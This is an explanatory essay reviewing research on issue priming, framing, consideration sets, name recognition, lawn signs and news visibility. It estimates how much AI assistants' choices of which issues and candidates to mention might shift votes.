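Suppose a voter rates two candidates out of 10 on crime and health. X gets 8 on crime and 4 on health, while Y gets 5 and 7. In a simple model, the voter multiplies each rating by the weight they give that issue and adds up the results:

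$$E_j = \sum_i w_i r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the voter's rating of candidate *j* on issue *i*, and $w_i$ is the weight of issue *i*. The weights add up to 1.

| Weight on crime | Weight on health | X's total | Y's total | Preferred candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 | Y |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | X |

The voter's opinion of each candidate on each issue is the same in every row. Only the weights change, which is what priming does. The idea goes back to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, in which Iyengar, Peters and Kinder found that viewers gave prominent problems more weight when judging the president. An assistant that kept bringing up crime could therefore move this voter from Y to X without taking a side on crime or on the candidates.

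The size of the swing depends on how much one candidate's lead over the other varies between issues. X is 3 points ahead on crime and 3 points behind on health, a difference of 6. Moving 0.2 of the weight from health to crime shifts the comparison by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, enough to turn Y's lead of 0.6 into a lead of 0.6 for X. If X were ahead by the same margin on both issues, moving weight between them would not change X's overall lead.

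Party loyalty can also keep the vote from changing. If the voter adds 2 points to Y's total because Y belongs to their usual party, Y wins by 8.2 to 5.6 before the change and by 7.8 to 6.4 after it.

Half the swing comes from health losing weight. If crime rose to 0.6 and health stayed at 0.6, both candidates would score 7.2. *Reconceptualizing Cognitive Media Effects Theory and Research Under the Judged Usability Model* (Lee and McLeod, 2020) reviews evidence that issues compete for weight because people can keep only a few in mind at once. For example, when the Iran-Contra scandal made foreign policy count for more in Americans' judgments of Ronald Reagan, aid to Black Americans came to count for less. So the issues an assistant leaves out may matter as much as those it mentions.

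The same answer can push two voters in opposite directions, because giving crime more weight would move each voter towards whichever candidate they trust more on crime. A candidate gains overall only if voters broadly agree on who is better on the issue, as they often do when a party has campaigned on it for years. In that case, an assistant could name both candidates equally often and still help one of them through its choice of issues, so an audit needs to count issues as well as names.

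### Coming to mind or seeming important

Researchers disagree about why coverage changes the weight people give an issue. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) explains the change by *accessibility*, or how easily something comes to mind. On this account, people judge politicians by the considerations they recall most easily, and spending time on an issue makes it easier to recall, whatever the coverage said about it.

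Lee and McLeod think that people who recall an issue still decide whether it is important and relevant before using it to judge a politician. In their example, heavy coverage of a president who cheats at golf would make the cheating easy to remember, but few people would treat it as a national problem or rate the president's performance lower because of it.

The evidence they review mostly supports them. Miller (2007) gave some people a word-search puzzle with words related to an issue, and gave others news stories about crime. The puzzle made its issue easier to recall, but only the news stories made people think that the issue was more important. An earlier experiment by Miller and Krosnick (2000) tested priming itself. Ease of recall did not explain the change in how people judged the president. The perceived national importance of the issue did, but only among people who knew a lot about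 politics and trusted the media.

Accessibility probably still plays some part. Lee and McLeod accept that people who lack the motivation or ability to assess an issue may rely on whatever comes to mind. News stories also tend to make an issue easier to recall and seem more important, so the two explanations are hard to separate outside a laboratory.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI assistants. If a mention works through accessibility, even a passing mention of crime should raise its weight a little, but the effect should fade as the voter turns to other things. If it works through perceived importance, the effect should depend on why the voter thinks the assistant brought up crime. "Crime is one of the main issues in this election" should have a larger effect than a list of twelve policy areas that happens to include crime. The effect should also be larger for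 a voter who trusts the assistant's judgment, and it may last longer than one that works through accessibility.

A mention can even lower an issue's weight in a voter's decision, according to Lee and McLeod, who call this *reverse priming*. Suppose an assistant writes, "Crime has halved since 2010, and the county council has little control over the police." An auditor would count that as a mention of crime, but a voter could reasonably conclude that crime shouldn't affect their choice.

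### Framing and learning

An answer can also change the ratings. In the table below, the voter initially gives crime a weight of 0.4, so Y leads 6.2 to 5.6.

| Effect | What the assistant writes | What changes for the voter | New totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Several answers that bring up crime | The weight on crime rises to 0.6 | X 6.4, Y 5.8 |
| Learning | "Y plans to close the county's only hospital." | Y's health rating falls from 7 to 5 | X 5.6, Y 5.0 |
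| Framing | An answer that presents crime as a result of poverty | On crime, X falls from 8 to 5 and Y rises from 5 to 7 | X 4.4, Y 7.0 |

With framing, the voter still thinks about crime but judges the candidates' records on it by a different standard. Scheufele and Tewksbury give the example of a news story that links taxes to unemployment. Readers who accept the link may start to judge tax plans by their effect on jobs. For Scheufele and Tewksbury, priming affects whether people think about an issue and framing affects how they think about it.

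The distinction between priming and framing is less clear if priming works through perceived importance. Scheufele (2000) describes a study by Nelson and colleagues in which perceived importance explained most of a framing effect and accessibility explained little. Priming and framing may then involve much the same mental process. For example, priming changes how much weight voters give crime relative to health, while framing changes how much weight they give poverty relative to policing when thinking about crime.

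Priming and learning can be even harder to tell apart, because both led the voter in the table to switch from Y to X. A survey that recorded only the vote would not show which had caused the switch. Lenz (2009) argues in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* that voters in supposed cases of priming had often learned their party's position and adopted it.

Which effect occurs may depend on how settled the voter's views are. Tesler (2014), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argues that new attention to an issue should usually prime firm attitudes but change weaker ones. If so, a chatbot's answer about immigration might lead someone with strong views to give the issue more weight. An answer about flood defences might instead change a voter's opinion of them, since few people have firm views on the subject.

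### Getting into the consideration set

Issue weighting assumes that the voter is already comparing the candidates, but when many parties are standing, most voters compare only a few. *Consideration set models of electoral choice* (Oscarsson and Rosema, 2019) describes how voters narrow the parties on the ballot to an *awareness set*, the parties they know, then to a *consideration set*, and finally to the one they vote for.

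A party's share of the vote is then the product of three fractions:

$$P(\text{vote}) = P(\text{aware}) \times P(\text{considers} \mid \text{aware}) \times P(\text{chooses} \mid \text{considers})$$

Suppose half the voters in the invented county have heard of the Green List, 40% of those would consider it, and a quarter of those who would consider it vote for it. The party then gets 5% of the vote. If AI assistants began to mention the party and awareness rose to 80%, its vote would rise to 8%, as long as the other two fractions stayed the same.

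They might not stay the same, because people who care about the environment have probably already heard of the Green List. If only 10% of the newly aware voters would consider the party, its vote would rise to 5.75%. A mention lets a party compete for a vote, but how many votes it wins still depends on what it offers.

Strictly, the model implies that nobody can vote for a party they haven't heard of, but Oscarsson and Rosema accept that voters don't always follow it. Most ballot papers list every candidate, so a voter may discover a party in the polling booth. Being left out of an assistant's answer should therefore hurt a party most among people who decide before they see the ballot.

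When voters don't choose an established party, it is usually because they don't consider it rather than because they haven't heard of it. *Consideration Sets for Party Choice* (Oskarson, Oscarsson and Boije, 2015) describes voters as entering a campaign with a few parties already in mind, their consideration set. These sets seem fairly stable. Rekker and Rosema (2019), in *How (often) do voters change their consideration sets?*, used surveys that followed the same voters over time in Sweden and the Netherlands. Many voters changed which party they intended to vote for, but they mostly switched to another party in their set. The sets largely followed the left-right divide, so a few more mentions of a well-known right-wing party are unlikely to make a left-wing voter consider it.

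Some voters may also start by ruling out any candidate who falls below a minimum rating on an issue. In the issue-weighting model, by contrast, a high rating on one issue can make up for a low rating on another. A voter who drops every candidate rated below 5 on health would reject X, who has a 4, no matter how much weight they would later have given to crime. If the same voter applied that minimum to crime instead, both X and Y would remain. An assistant that draws attention to health could therefore lead the voter to rule out X before comparing the two candidates overall.

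A party also benefits when voters consider no other party. *What consideration sets can teach us about electoral competition* (Steenbergen and Willi, 2019) distinguishes between whether voters consider a party at all and whether they consider it alone. If an assistant tells a habitual Civic Union voter about the Green List, the Civic Union may have to compete for that vote. Leaving small parties out of answers should therefore help large ones, even if the assistant mentions the large parties no more often than before.

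### Recognising a name

A voter who has heard of every candidate may still favour the most familiar name. One possible reason is that people come to like things they have encountered before. Another is that voters take a familiar name as a sign that the candidate is *viable* (has a realistic chance of winning), and they prefer not to waste their vote.

In laboratory experiments, Kam and Zechmeister (2013), in *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. The advantage of a familiar name disappeared once people knew which candidate was the incumbent. In a summary of the research, Kam (2013) says the effect is limited to races in which voters have very little information, but adds that most choices on American ballots are of this kind.

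The two explanations predict different results when an answer also reports the polls. If familiarity makes voters like a candidate more, being named should help even a candidate polling at 2%. If familiarity makes a candidate seem more viable, the poll figure should cancel most of the gain, because voters no longer have to guess the candidate's chances from the name. Some assistants look up polls when asked about a race, and in those answers a candidate's reported standing may matter more than how often the name is repeated.

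Seeming viable could also help a candidate indirectly. In experiments published in *The Journal of Politics*, Stephen Utych and Cindy Kam found that people read more about viable candidates, rated them more highly and were more likely to vote for them. A chatbot user might ask follow-up questions only about the candidates who seem to have a chance and never learn what the others propose.

Mentions add less recognition the better known a candidate already is. Suppose a voter has a 10% chance of remembering an unknown name each time they read it. After five mentions, about 41% of the voters who didn't know the name would remember it. This would raise recognition from 20% to 53% for a little-known candidate, but by less than one point for a leader whom 98% of voters already know.

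An unfavourable mention also makes a name more familiar, so the net effect on an unknown candidate could go either way.

### When effects should be large or small

Consideration and familiarity should matter most when the candidates are little known. Issue weighting, however, requires voters to know something about the candidates, because otherwise they have no ratings to weight. The table shows the predictions for all three routes across different races and voters.

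| Race and voter | Issue weighting | Consideration set | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many unknown candidates, voter with no favourite | Small, because the voter has few ratings | Large | Large, unless the voter has better information |
| New party among several established ones, undecided voter | Small for the new party | Large for the new party | Moderate |
| Several established parties, undecided voter | Potentially large | Small, because the set is stable | Small |
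| Two famous candidates, undecided voter | Potentially large | Almost none | Almost none |
| Two famous candidates, decided voter | Almost none | None | Almost none |

A consideration set must be smaller than the full list of candidates but larger than the final choice, which is impossible when only two people are standing. Oscarsson and Rosema suggest that this is partly why researchers in the United States have paid little attention to the idea. They expect it to be more useful there for primaries with many candidates, and for independents. In *Candidate Name Exposure and Voting*, Wandersman, Stang and Schaffner (1981) studied a race with 27 candidates and found that those whose names appeared more on posters tended to win more votes.

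The omissions from ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor of Arizona are therefore more worrying than similar omissions would be in a two-person race in November. Several of the candidates were presumably unknown to most voters, and primary voters can't choose by party because all the candidates belong to the same one.

The prediction for two famous candidates applies to mentions of their names rather than of issues. Voters already know who the main candidates for president are, so naming one of them twice as often should have almost no effect through consideration or familiarity. But an undecided voter probably has opinions about both candidates on several issues, and mentioning one of those issues could still move the voter toward one candidate. That effect should be close to zero only if the voter has already decided, or if the two candidates compare in much the same way on every issue.

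### Television news and answers to a question

Most of this theory comes from research on newspapers and television, where editors choose the issues and a large audience receives the same selection, but the user of an AI assistant chooses the question. Someone who asks about crime already has it in mind and may give it a high weight, which leaves less room for priming. Lee and McLeod describe a 1984 experiment in which economic news didn't increase the weight viewers gave the economy, apparently because they already considered it very important.

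This also makes cause and effect harder to separate. If people who read many answers about immigration judge politicians by their immigration policies, the answers may have made immigration matter more to them, or these people may have asked about immigration because it already mattered to them.

A user who asks a narrow question such as "Who has a plan for the hospitals?" chooses the issue but usually has less control over which names the assistant mentions. Consideration and familiarity are therefore more plausible routes to a changed vote than issue weighting. An open question such as "What should I know about the election?" is closer to television news, because the assistant selects both the issues and the names.

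A single answer from an AI assistant might affect its reader more than a single news item. Research on agenda-setting has found larger effects on people who want guidance about an issue, and someone who asks a chatbot about an election presumably wants it. The answer may also show which candidates are viable more directly than a poster can. If an assistant writes "The main candidates are" and gives two names, the user may well conclude that the others have no chance.

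Television news repeats its choices for weeks to a large audience, while a voter may ask an assistant about an election only once. If 8% of adults use chatbots for election information, their average effect on each user would have to be 12.5 times that of a message that reached everyone to move the total vote by the same amount.

The total effect also depends on whether different users get the same names. If an assistant always names the same minor candidate, that person gets all the benefit, much as if every news programme had interviewed them. Each user sees only one private answer, so they cannot notice the pattern.

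## Experiments with news agendas and candidate names

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of news coverage from the interests people already had. Experimenters avoid this by randomly assigning what people see, and have done so with television news, newspaper websites, names on a screen and roadside signs. However, few of these experiments varied attention alone, and even fewer measured real votes.

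### Edited television news

Iyengar and colleagues ran two experiments in New Haven, Connecticut, in November 1980 and February 1981. They paid residents $20 each to come to Yale on four consecutive days and watch what they believed was the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had edited the recordings. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in US defence, lasting 18 minutes in total, while 15 saw nothing about defence. In the second, each of 44 people saw extra stories about one problem (defence, pollution or inflation), and the researchers cut any stories about the other two.

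Participants rated the importance of eight national problems on a scale from 4 to 20, before the first broadcast and again 24 hours after the last one. In the first experiment, the final rating for defence was about 1.7 points higher among people who had seen the defence stories than in the control group, after adjusting for initial ratings. This moved defence from sixth place to second. The change in rank seems larger than the change in score, presumably because several problems had similar scores.

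The second experiment had similar results for defence and pollution. Inflation didn't become more important to those who saw stories about it, but it had started at an average of 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for an increase.

To test for priming, the researchers asked participants to rate Jimmy Carter's handling of each problem and his overall performance as president. If the news primes defence, participants' ratings of Carter on defence should be more closely related to their overall ratings among those who saw the defence stories. The table shows the correlations, adjusted for party loyalty.

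| Stories added | Viewers who saw them | Other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence (first experiment) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence (second experiment) | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction. But with about 15 people in each group, a standard test for comparing correlations shows that only the defence difference in the second experiment would be unlikely to arise by chance. Another result, from the first experiment, was in the opposite direction to the prediction. The correlation between Carter's rating on defence and his perceived competence was 0.03 among people who saw the defence stories and 0.58 among those who didn't.

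The researchers didn't hold valence constant either. The added stories covered dilapidated National Guard equipment, poorly educated recruits and Soviet superiority in tanks. They gave viewers a reason to think about defence and also to think worse of Carter's record on it. The correlation could also have risen because viewers who already disliked Carter blamed him for the problems they had just heard about. In that case, their overall opinion would have shaped their rating on defence, which is the reverse of priming.

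Neither experiment measured effects on votes. The first took place just after Carter had lost the election, and the second after he had left office. The observed effects lasted at least a day, but the researchers didn't test whether they lasted longer.

Iyengar and colleagues mention two later experiments that again showed both agenda-setting and priming. Priming was stronger when the news portrayed the president as responsible for the problem. In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder later added an analysis of opinion surveys to their experiments and concluded that issues became more important to viewers when the national news covered them at length.

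### Which viewers change

Iyengar and colleagues also asked participants in the second experiment what they had thought about each story they remembered. Some had objected to the news, including one viewer who wrote that a pollution story was overdone because the reporter admitted there was no evidence of a link to lung disease. The more such objections people listed, the less important the problem became to them compared with other viewers (a correlation of −0.40). People who knew more about politics raised more objections. How many stories people remembered made no detectable difference.

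This suggests that the least informed viewers are the easiest to influence. But Miller and Krosnick's experiment, described in the previous section, found priming only among people who knew a lot about politics and trusted the media.

The two results may be compatible because they concern different effects. Anyone can come to see crime as important after a week of crime stories, but priming requires some knowledge of the president's record. Trust could also matter, since a knowledgeable viewer who trusts the news has less reason to argue with it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, and 44 people are too few to settle who is most susceptible.

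### Randomising what real outlets publish

Participants in a laboratory experiment watch news stories that they could ignore at home. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) therefore persuaded 48 mostly small US media outlets to take part in their research, and 33 of the outlets joined the main experiments.

For each experiment, the researchers chose a policy area, such as jobs, immigration or climate. Two to five outlets then agreed on a subject within that area and prepared articles about it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and a random draw decided which week the articles would appear. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts about the policy area.

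On the first day after publication, the number of posts in the policy area rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. The effect faded to roughly zero by the sixth day. Over the week it came to 13,166 extra posts, which King, Schneer and White describe as a 62.7% increase relative to an average day's volume. Relative to the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4%, which better reflects how much more people discussed the subject that week.

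The increase is still large for about three small outlets. The number of different people posting also rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from people who already posted a lot. It didn't clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans, men and women, or regions of the country. The researchers chose weeks they expected to be quiet, so the same articles might have had less effect during a major news event.

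Stance varied along with attention in this experiment too. The outlets published ordinary journalism, including opinion pieces, and the balance of opinion on Twitter shifted 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. The researchers can't tell whether anyone changed their mind or people who already agreed became more likely to post. They didn't measure votes or what individuals considered important.

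A later project suggests that people's opinions may be harder to change than what they discuss. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, run with Focus Online, a large German news site. The experiments, each with about 3,200 to 4,300 participants, compared the effects of true and false news stories. The stories had large effects on what readers believed the facts to be, but about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term.

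Anand and colleagues varied the content of the news, not the amount, so their results are only indirect evidence about salience. But if a story can change people's beliefs about crime rates without changing their attitudes, extra attention to crime may not change their votes either.

### A name and almost nothing else

Experiments with names come closer to varying salience alone, because a name takes no position. Government Executive's *Is Hillary Clinton’s Famous Name Boosting Her in Early 2016 Polls?* (2015) describes one of the laboratory experiments by Kam and Zechmeister. Participants watched letters and words flash past on a screen. For half of them, the words included "Griffin", shown for a total of 40 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Participants then chose between two invented candidates, Mike Williams and Ben Griffin, with no information about either.

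According to Government Executive, Griffin had a 5-point advantage among people who had seen the name. It is unclear whether this means a lead over Williams or a gain over the other half of the participants. The election was imaginary, and people voted shortly after seeing the name. The advantage disappeared when participants learned which candidate was the incumbent.

People can read the names an AI assistant mentions, so an experiment with visible names is a better comparison than a subliminal one. In *Headlines win elections* (2023), Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues asked people recruited online to look through 40 pages of a newspaper from an invented country. Each page had a headline, a picture and the latest movements of five share prices. Participants could earn 50 cents by picking the best-performing share at the end, so they had no reason to study the headlines. Each headline named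 a politician called either Smith or Jones, and in the first three experiments one of the two appeared in 95% of the headlines. The researchers then asked participants which politician they would elect as the country's leader.

| Headlines | Participants | Voted for the frequent name | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to positive | 88 | 81.8% | 73.8–89.9% |
| Clearly negative | 89 | 41.6% | 31.3–51.8% |
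| Balanced mix | 144 | 63.2% | 55.3–71.1% |
| Balanced mix, with the other name never appearing | 143 | 69.2% | 61.7–76.8% |

If the headlines had no effect, half the participants would have chosen each name. The balanced mix is the fairest test of salience because good and bad headlines should roughly cancel out. It gave the name mentioned more often a 13-point advantage. With positive headlines the advantage was 32 points, so more than half of that probably came from what the headlines reported. With negative headlines there was no advantage, and possibly a small disadvantage. For an unknown candidate, whether the mentions are positive or negative seems to matter at least as much as how many there are.

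In the two experiments with balanced headlines, participants also rated the frequently named politician as more active and more assertive. Those who perceived a bigger difference in activity were somewhat more likely to vote for that politician, but assertiveness ratings didn't predict votes. Perhaps participants assumed that a politician who is often in the news is getting things done. That would be a sensible guess in a country they had never heard of, but most real voters have better evidence.

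Other features of the design also favoured a large effect. Participants voted immediately and saw no party labels, and one politician received 19 times as many mentions as the other. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably don't apply to partisan voters. They also cite a field experiment in which Twitter users followed a real politician for a month. The users came to feel more positively about the politician, but the researchers who ran it found no effect on how they voted.

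### Yard signs and real votes

Kam and Zechmeister also put up signs with the name of their invented candidate, Ben Griffin, near a school during a local election campaign. The Nashville radio station WPLN reported that there were only four signs and that the researchers sent out a survey three days later. According to Kam, people exposed to the signs supported Griffin more than a comparison group did. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who would pass the school, and the survey measured stated support for a man who wasn't on the ballot.

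Green, Krasno and colleagues (2015) measured actual votes in *The effects of lawn signs on vote outcomes*. They worked with four campaigns in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania and randomly chose which voting precincts would get signs in the two to four weeks before election day. The table shows how much the signs changed the vote share of the side that put them up, after adjusting for earlier elections. As a rough guide, the true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

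| Race | What the sign displayed | Precincts | Effect in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, upstate New York | Candidate's name, office and website | 88 | +2.5 | 1.7 |
| Mayoral primary, Albany | Candidate's name and party, on supporters' lawns | 69 | −1.4 | 5.7 |
| Governor, Virginia | An attack on the opponent | 131 | +1.8 | 0.9 |
| County commissioner primary, Pennsylvania | Two names and "The Conservative Team" | 88 | −1.2 | 2.6 |
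| All four combined | | 376 | +1.7 | 0.7 |

Green later told WUSF (2022) that the effect was 1 to 2 percentage points, "hardly earth shattering, but not nothing, either." This figure is probably about right for signs in general, but it isn't a good estimate of the effect of seeing a name.

The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise experiments, so Virginia gets about 70% of the weight. The Virginia signs read "For Sale: Terry McAuliffe" and urged voters not to "sellout" the state. They never named Ken Cuccinelli, the candidate they were meant to help. If being named were enough to win votes, these signs should have helped McAuliffe. The other three experiments average 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is compatible with no effect.

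Results were slightly negative in the two races where voters probably knew least about the candidates, the primaries in Albany and Pennsylvania. The familiarity theory predicts the opposite, but both estimates are too imprecise to provide much evidence against it. Green and colleagues conclude that name recognition doesn't seem to be necessary for signs to work, and suggest that signs may work by making a candidate look viable.

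Precincts next to those with signs gained almost as much, 1.5 points on average. This is believable because people drive through neighbouring precincts. But it meant the researchers had to compare both groups with the few precincts that had no signs nearby, such as 25 in Virginia. If those were unusually unfavourable for some other reason, both estimates would be too high.

Even a campaign sign with only a name on it shows passers-by that somebody wants them to vote for that person, and a sign on a neighbour's lawn is close to an endorsement. An AI assistant that lists six candidates gives no such signal about any of them, so each mention might have less effect than a sign. But a voter who has just asked who is running is paying far more attention than a passing driver.

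The signs had no detectable effect on turnout (about 7 extra votes per precinct, with a standard error of 9.5). In a larger experiment, *Do Billboard Advertisements Increase Voter Turnout?* (Green, Ong and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 298 billboards in a high-profile election and estimated effects on turnout close to zero. Both results suggest that brief roadside messages have little effect on people's behaviour, though neither rules out an effect on whom people choose.

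### The order of names on the ballot

Some US states rotate or randomly draw the order of names on the ballot. This creates a natural experiment on actual votes in which stance is constant, because every voter gets the same names with the same descriptions. Researchers have generally found a small advantage for the candidate listed first. It tends to be larger in primaries and in races without party labels than for major-party candidates in a general election.

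Ballot order is a good guide to what might happen when an assistant always lists the same candidate first, but a poor guide to omission, since even the last candidate on a ballot is still listed. Ballot order also influences people as they vote, so its effect has no time to fade. A voter may read an assistant's list days earlier and then see the names in a different order on the ballot.

### How large an effect is plausible

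For an obscure candidate, the 13-point advantage in the balanced-headline experiment is probably close to the upper limit for the effect of frequency alone, because it required a 95–5 split of mentions and voters who knew nothing else. If the effect were proportional to the gap in mentions, which Pfister and colleagues didn't test, a 60–40 split would produce an advantage of about 3 points in the same setting. Real voters, who have party labels and other sources of information, would presumably be influenced less.

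If 8% of voters read the assistant's answers and each became 3 percentage points more likely to choose the candidate, the candidate would gain 24 votes in an election with 10,000 voters. If all those votes came from a single rival, the margin between them would change by 48. That could decide a seat on a county council, but it would rarely change the result of a larger race.

Extra mentions of a well-known candidate's name should have almost no effect, and Kam told Government Executive that name recognition is unlikely to be a factor in general elections. But early in a primary campaign, even a leading candidate can be unknown to many voters. In a CNN poll from March 2015, 99% of respondents were familiar with Hillary Clinton, but 48% had never heard of Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin, who was in second place for the Republican nomination.

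In a race between two famous candidates, the effect of mentioning issues is much less certain. Edited newscasts raised the importance viewers gave to defence by about a tenth of the scale for at least a day, but none of the experiments with news agendas measured votes. If one reader in ten were torn between the candidates, and a steady emphasis on one issue tipped a tenth of those readers towards the same candidate, that candidate would gain 1 point among readers. The experiments are compatible with a gain of that size and with no gain at all.

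## News visibility and party support outside the laboratory

Studies of real campaigns can track voters' preferences over weeks or years of ordinary news, which the experiments couldn't do. But nobody assigns that news at random, so researchers have to work out whether coverage increases a party's support or popular parties get more coverage.

### The Chapel Hill study

Research on agenda-setting grew out of a survey of 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw (1972) asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and sorted the answers into issues such as foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights. They then used the same categories for political news from nine sources available in the town, including local newspapers, *Time* and the CBS evening news. They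 counted long or prominent stories as major items and the rest as minor ones.

The correlation between the emphasis the news gave each issue and the emphasis voters gave it was 0.97 for major items and 0.98 for minor ones.

These figures describe the town as a whole. McCombs and Shaw combined the voters' answers before comparing them with the news, so they did not test whether a person who read more about civil rights worried more about it. The correlation was also calculated across a short list of issues, so a very high figure is less surprising than it would be across 100 individual voters.

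The study also cannot show which way the influence ran, as Iyengar and colleagues pointed out when explaining why experiments were needed. Editors may have covered crime because their readers were already worried about it. The Vietnam War could have put foreign policy high on both lists even if neither list had influenced the other.

In a later overview, McCombs reports that the vast majority of such comparisons find correlations of 0.5 or more. One, covering the 1960s, found a correlation of 0.78 between news magazine coverage and the problems Americans named in Gallup polls. McCombs takes these results as evidence of substantial influence. But most of them share the original study's ambiguity, and repeating the comparison doesn't remove it. Studies that measure news and opinion at many points in time are more useful because they can show which changed first.

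### Amount and tone of coverage

The Chapel Hill study measured concern about issues, not support for parties. Researchers who study party choice usually measure a party's *visibility* (its salience in the news) and the *tone* of its coverage (valence averaged over many stories). The two are hard to separate because a party that is doing well may get both more coverage and more favorable coverage.

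Hopmann, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of election news coverage*, included both a party's visibility and the tone towards it in one statistical model. They analysed Denmark's major news bulletins every day during the 2007 election campaign and combined the results with daily surveys of 5,083 people in total. Voters were more inclined to choose a party when it was more visible, even after the researchers controlled for tone, and also when the tone towards it was more positive.

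Most of the effect came from what the researchers call the information environment, the accumulated coverage available to everyone, rather than from the bulletins a person had watched. Only undecided voters also responded to their own viewing. News may have spread through conversation and other media. Alternatively, something outside the news, such as a strong campaign, may have both attracted reporters and won votes, including from people who never watched the bulletins. The 5,083 interviews do little to rule out this second possibility, because everyone interviewed on the same day had the same information environment and the campaign lasted only about three weeks.

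Other studies give tone or direct contact a larger role. Brandenburg and van Egmond (2011) followed voters through Britain's 2005 campaign and found that newspapers' slant affected how undecided voters rated the parties. Johann, Kleinen-von Königslöw and colleagues compared the visibility and tone of news with canvassing as explanations for why voters changed their minds during a campaign, and found in-person canvassing especially effective. Canvassers argue openly for a party, so the study compares news visibility with persuasion. Its result suggests that visibility is not among the stronger influences on a vote.

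### Immigration news and anti-immigrant parties

Much of the research on visibility concerns anti-immigrant parties, whose support can change quickly. According to LSE's *Exposure to news about immigration and crime is positively associated with support* (2015), the usual explanations, based on features of the parties and their countries, only partly account for these changes within a country. News coverage may help explain the rest because it varies from month to month.

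*Anti-immigrant party support and media visibility* (Vliegenthart, Boomgaarden and van Spanje, 2012) covers six anti-immigrant parties in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany over two decades. It tests whether media visibility came before party support or after it. The evidence was stronger for visibility coming first, particularly the visibility of party leaders.

*The impact of immigration news on anti-immigrant party support* reports a different result for one of the best-known cases, Geert Wilders's Dutch Freedom Party. The researchers searched almost 1.7 million articles published in three national newspapers between September 2004 and December 2017, and found that about 9% concerned immigration or immigrant groups. They compared the monthly figures with polls, controlling for actual immigration, crime, terrorist attacks and the economy.

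More immigration news in one month predicted more support for the Freedom Party in the next, but not for other parties in general. It made no detectable difference whether the articles named the Freedom Party, or whether they linked immigration to crime, terrorism or the economy. The centre-right Liberal Party could also benefit from immigration news, but only when the articles connected the party with immigration.

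The researchers explain this through *issue ownership*, the link voters make between an issue and a party. Dutch voters already associated immigration with Wilders, so an article on the issue could remind them of his party without naming it. The Liberals had a weaker claim to the issue, so they needed to be named.

The Dutch result doesn't quite contradict the study of six parties, because it concerns how often immigration articles named the Freedom Party, not how often the party appeared in the news overall. It is still a problem for measuring influence only by counting names. If it carried over to AI assistants, an assistant that often brought up immigration could help an anti-immigrant party it rarely mentioned.

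### Did coverage of UKIP follow its support?

Before Nigel Farage led Reform UK, he led the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union. Critics said the media gave UKIP too much attention. The BBC and the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, replied that the coverage reflected the party's growing support.

Murphy and Devine, in *Does Media Coverage Drive Public Support for UKIP*, tested both claims. For each month from January 2004 to April 2017, they took the party's standing in an Ipsos MORI poll and counted the articles in national newspapers that mentioned it, 65,416 in total. They then used a *Granger test*, which checks whether past changes in one series help to predict changes in another, beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. Leaving out the trend and the controls for elections, their equation for support is

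$$\Delta s_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{3} b_k\,\Delta s_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k\,\Delta m_{t-k} + e_t$$

Here $\Delta s_t$ is the change in the logarithm of support in month *t*, $\Delta m_{t-k}$ is the change in the logarithm of the number of articles *k* months earlier, and $e_t$ is the part the model doesn't explain. If coverage doesn't help to predict support, all three *c* coefficients should be zero. A second equation swaps the two series to test whether support helps to predict coverage.

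The table shows the *p*-values, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no relationship.

| Data | Coverage predicts later support | Support predicts later coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| Monthly, controlling for unemployment and concern about immigration | 0.039 | 0.73 |
| Weekly, 2010–2017 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

Coverage of the party predicted support for it, but not the reverse. The evidence that coverage predicted support is moderate, since the *p*-value of 0.03 is not far below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The evidence was weaker when Murphy and Devine counted coverage of the party's leaders instead.

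The effect was also small. Murphy and Devine estimate that even a month with an exceptional increase in coverage would raise UKIP's support by about 1 percentage point. The estimate is rough because they assume that the party was already at its peak of 16% and express the extra articles as a percentage of the highest monthly total, whereas their model uses growth since the previous month.

The first coefficient, 0.10, implies that if coverage doubled, a party polling at 10% would rise to about 10.7% the following month. The margin of error runs from roughly no gain to a gain of 1.5 points. If coverage stayed at the doubled level, the party would eventually reach about 11%.

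Coverage of UKIP sometimes grew much faster than that, from 123 articles in June 2012 to 948 in November. But under these coefficients, even an eightfold increase would raise support by only about a third. UKIP went from 3.1% of the vote in 2010 to 15% in the polls by April 2013. Murphy told reporters that the finding "doesn't mean media coverage is the main driver of Ukip support", according to Gulf Times' *Media coverage of Ukip helped to increase its support*.

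A bigger problem is that coverage and support also moved together within the same month. The Granger test uses only earlier months, so it can't show which moved first, or whether an event moved both. Murphy and Devine accept that they can't rule out either possibility. The weekly data help a little, but journalists can react to a poll within hours, so the order of changes within a week is still unclear.

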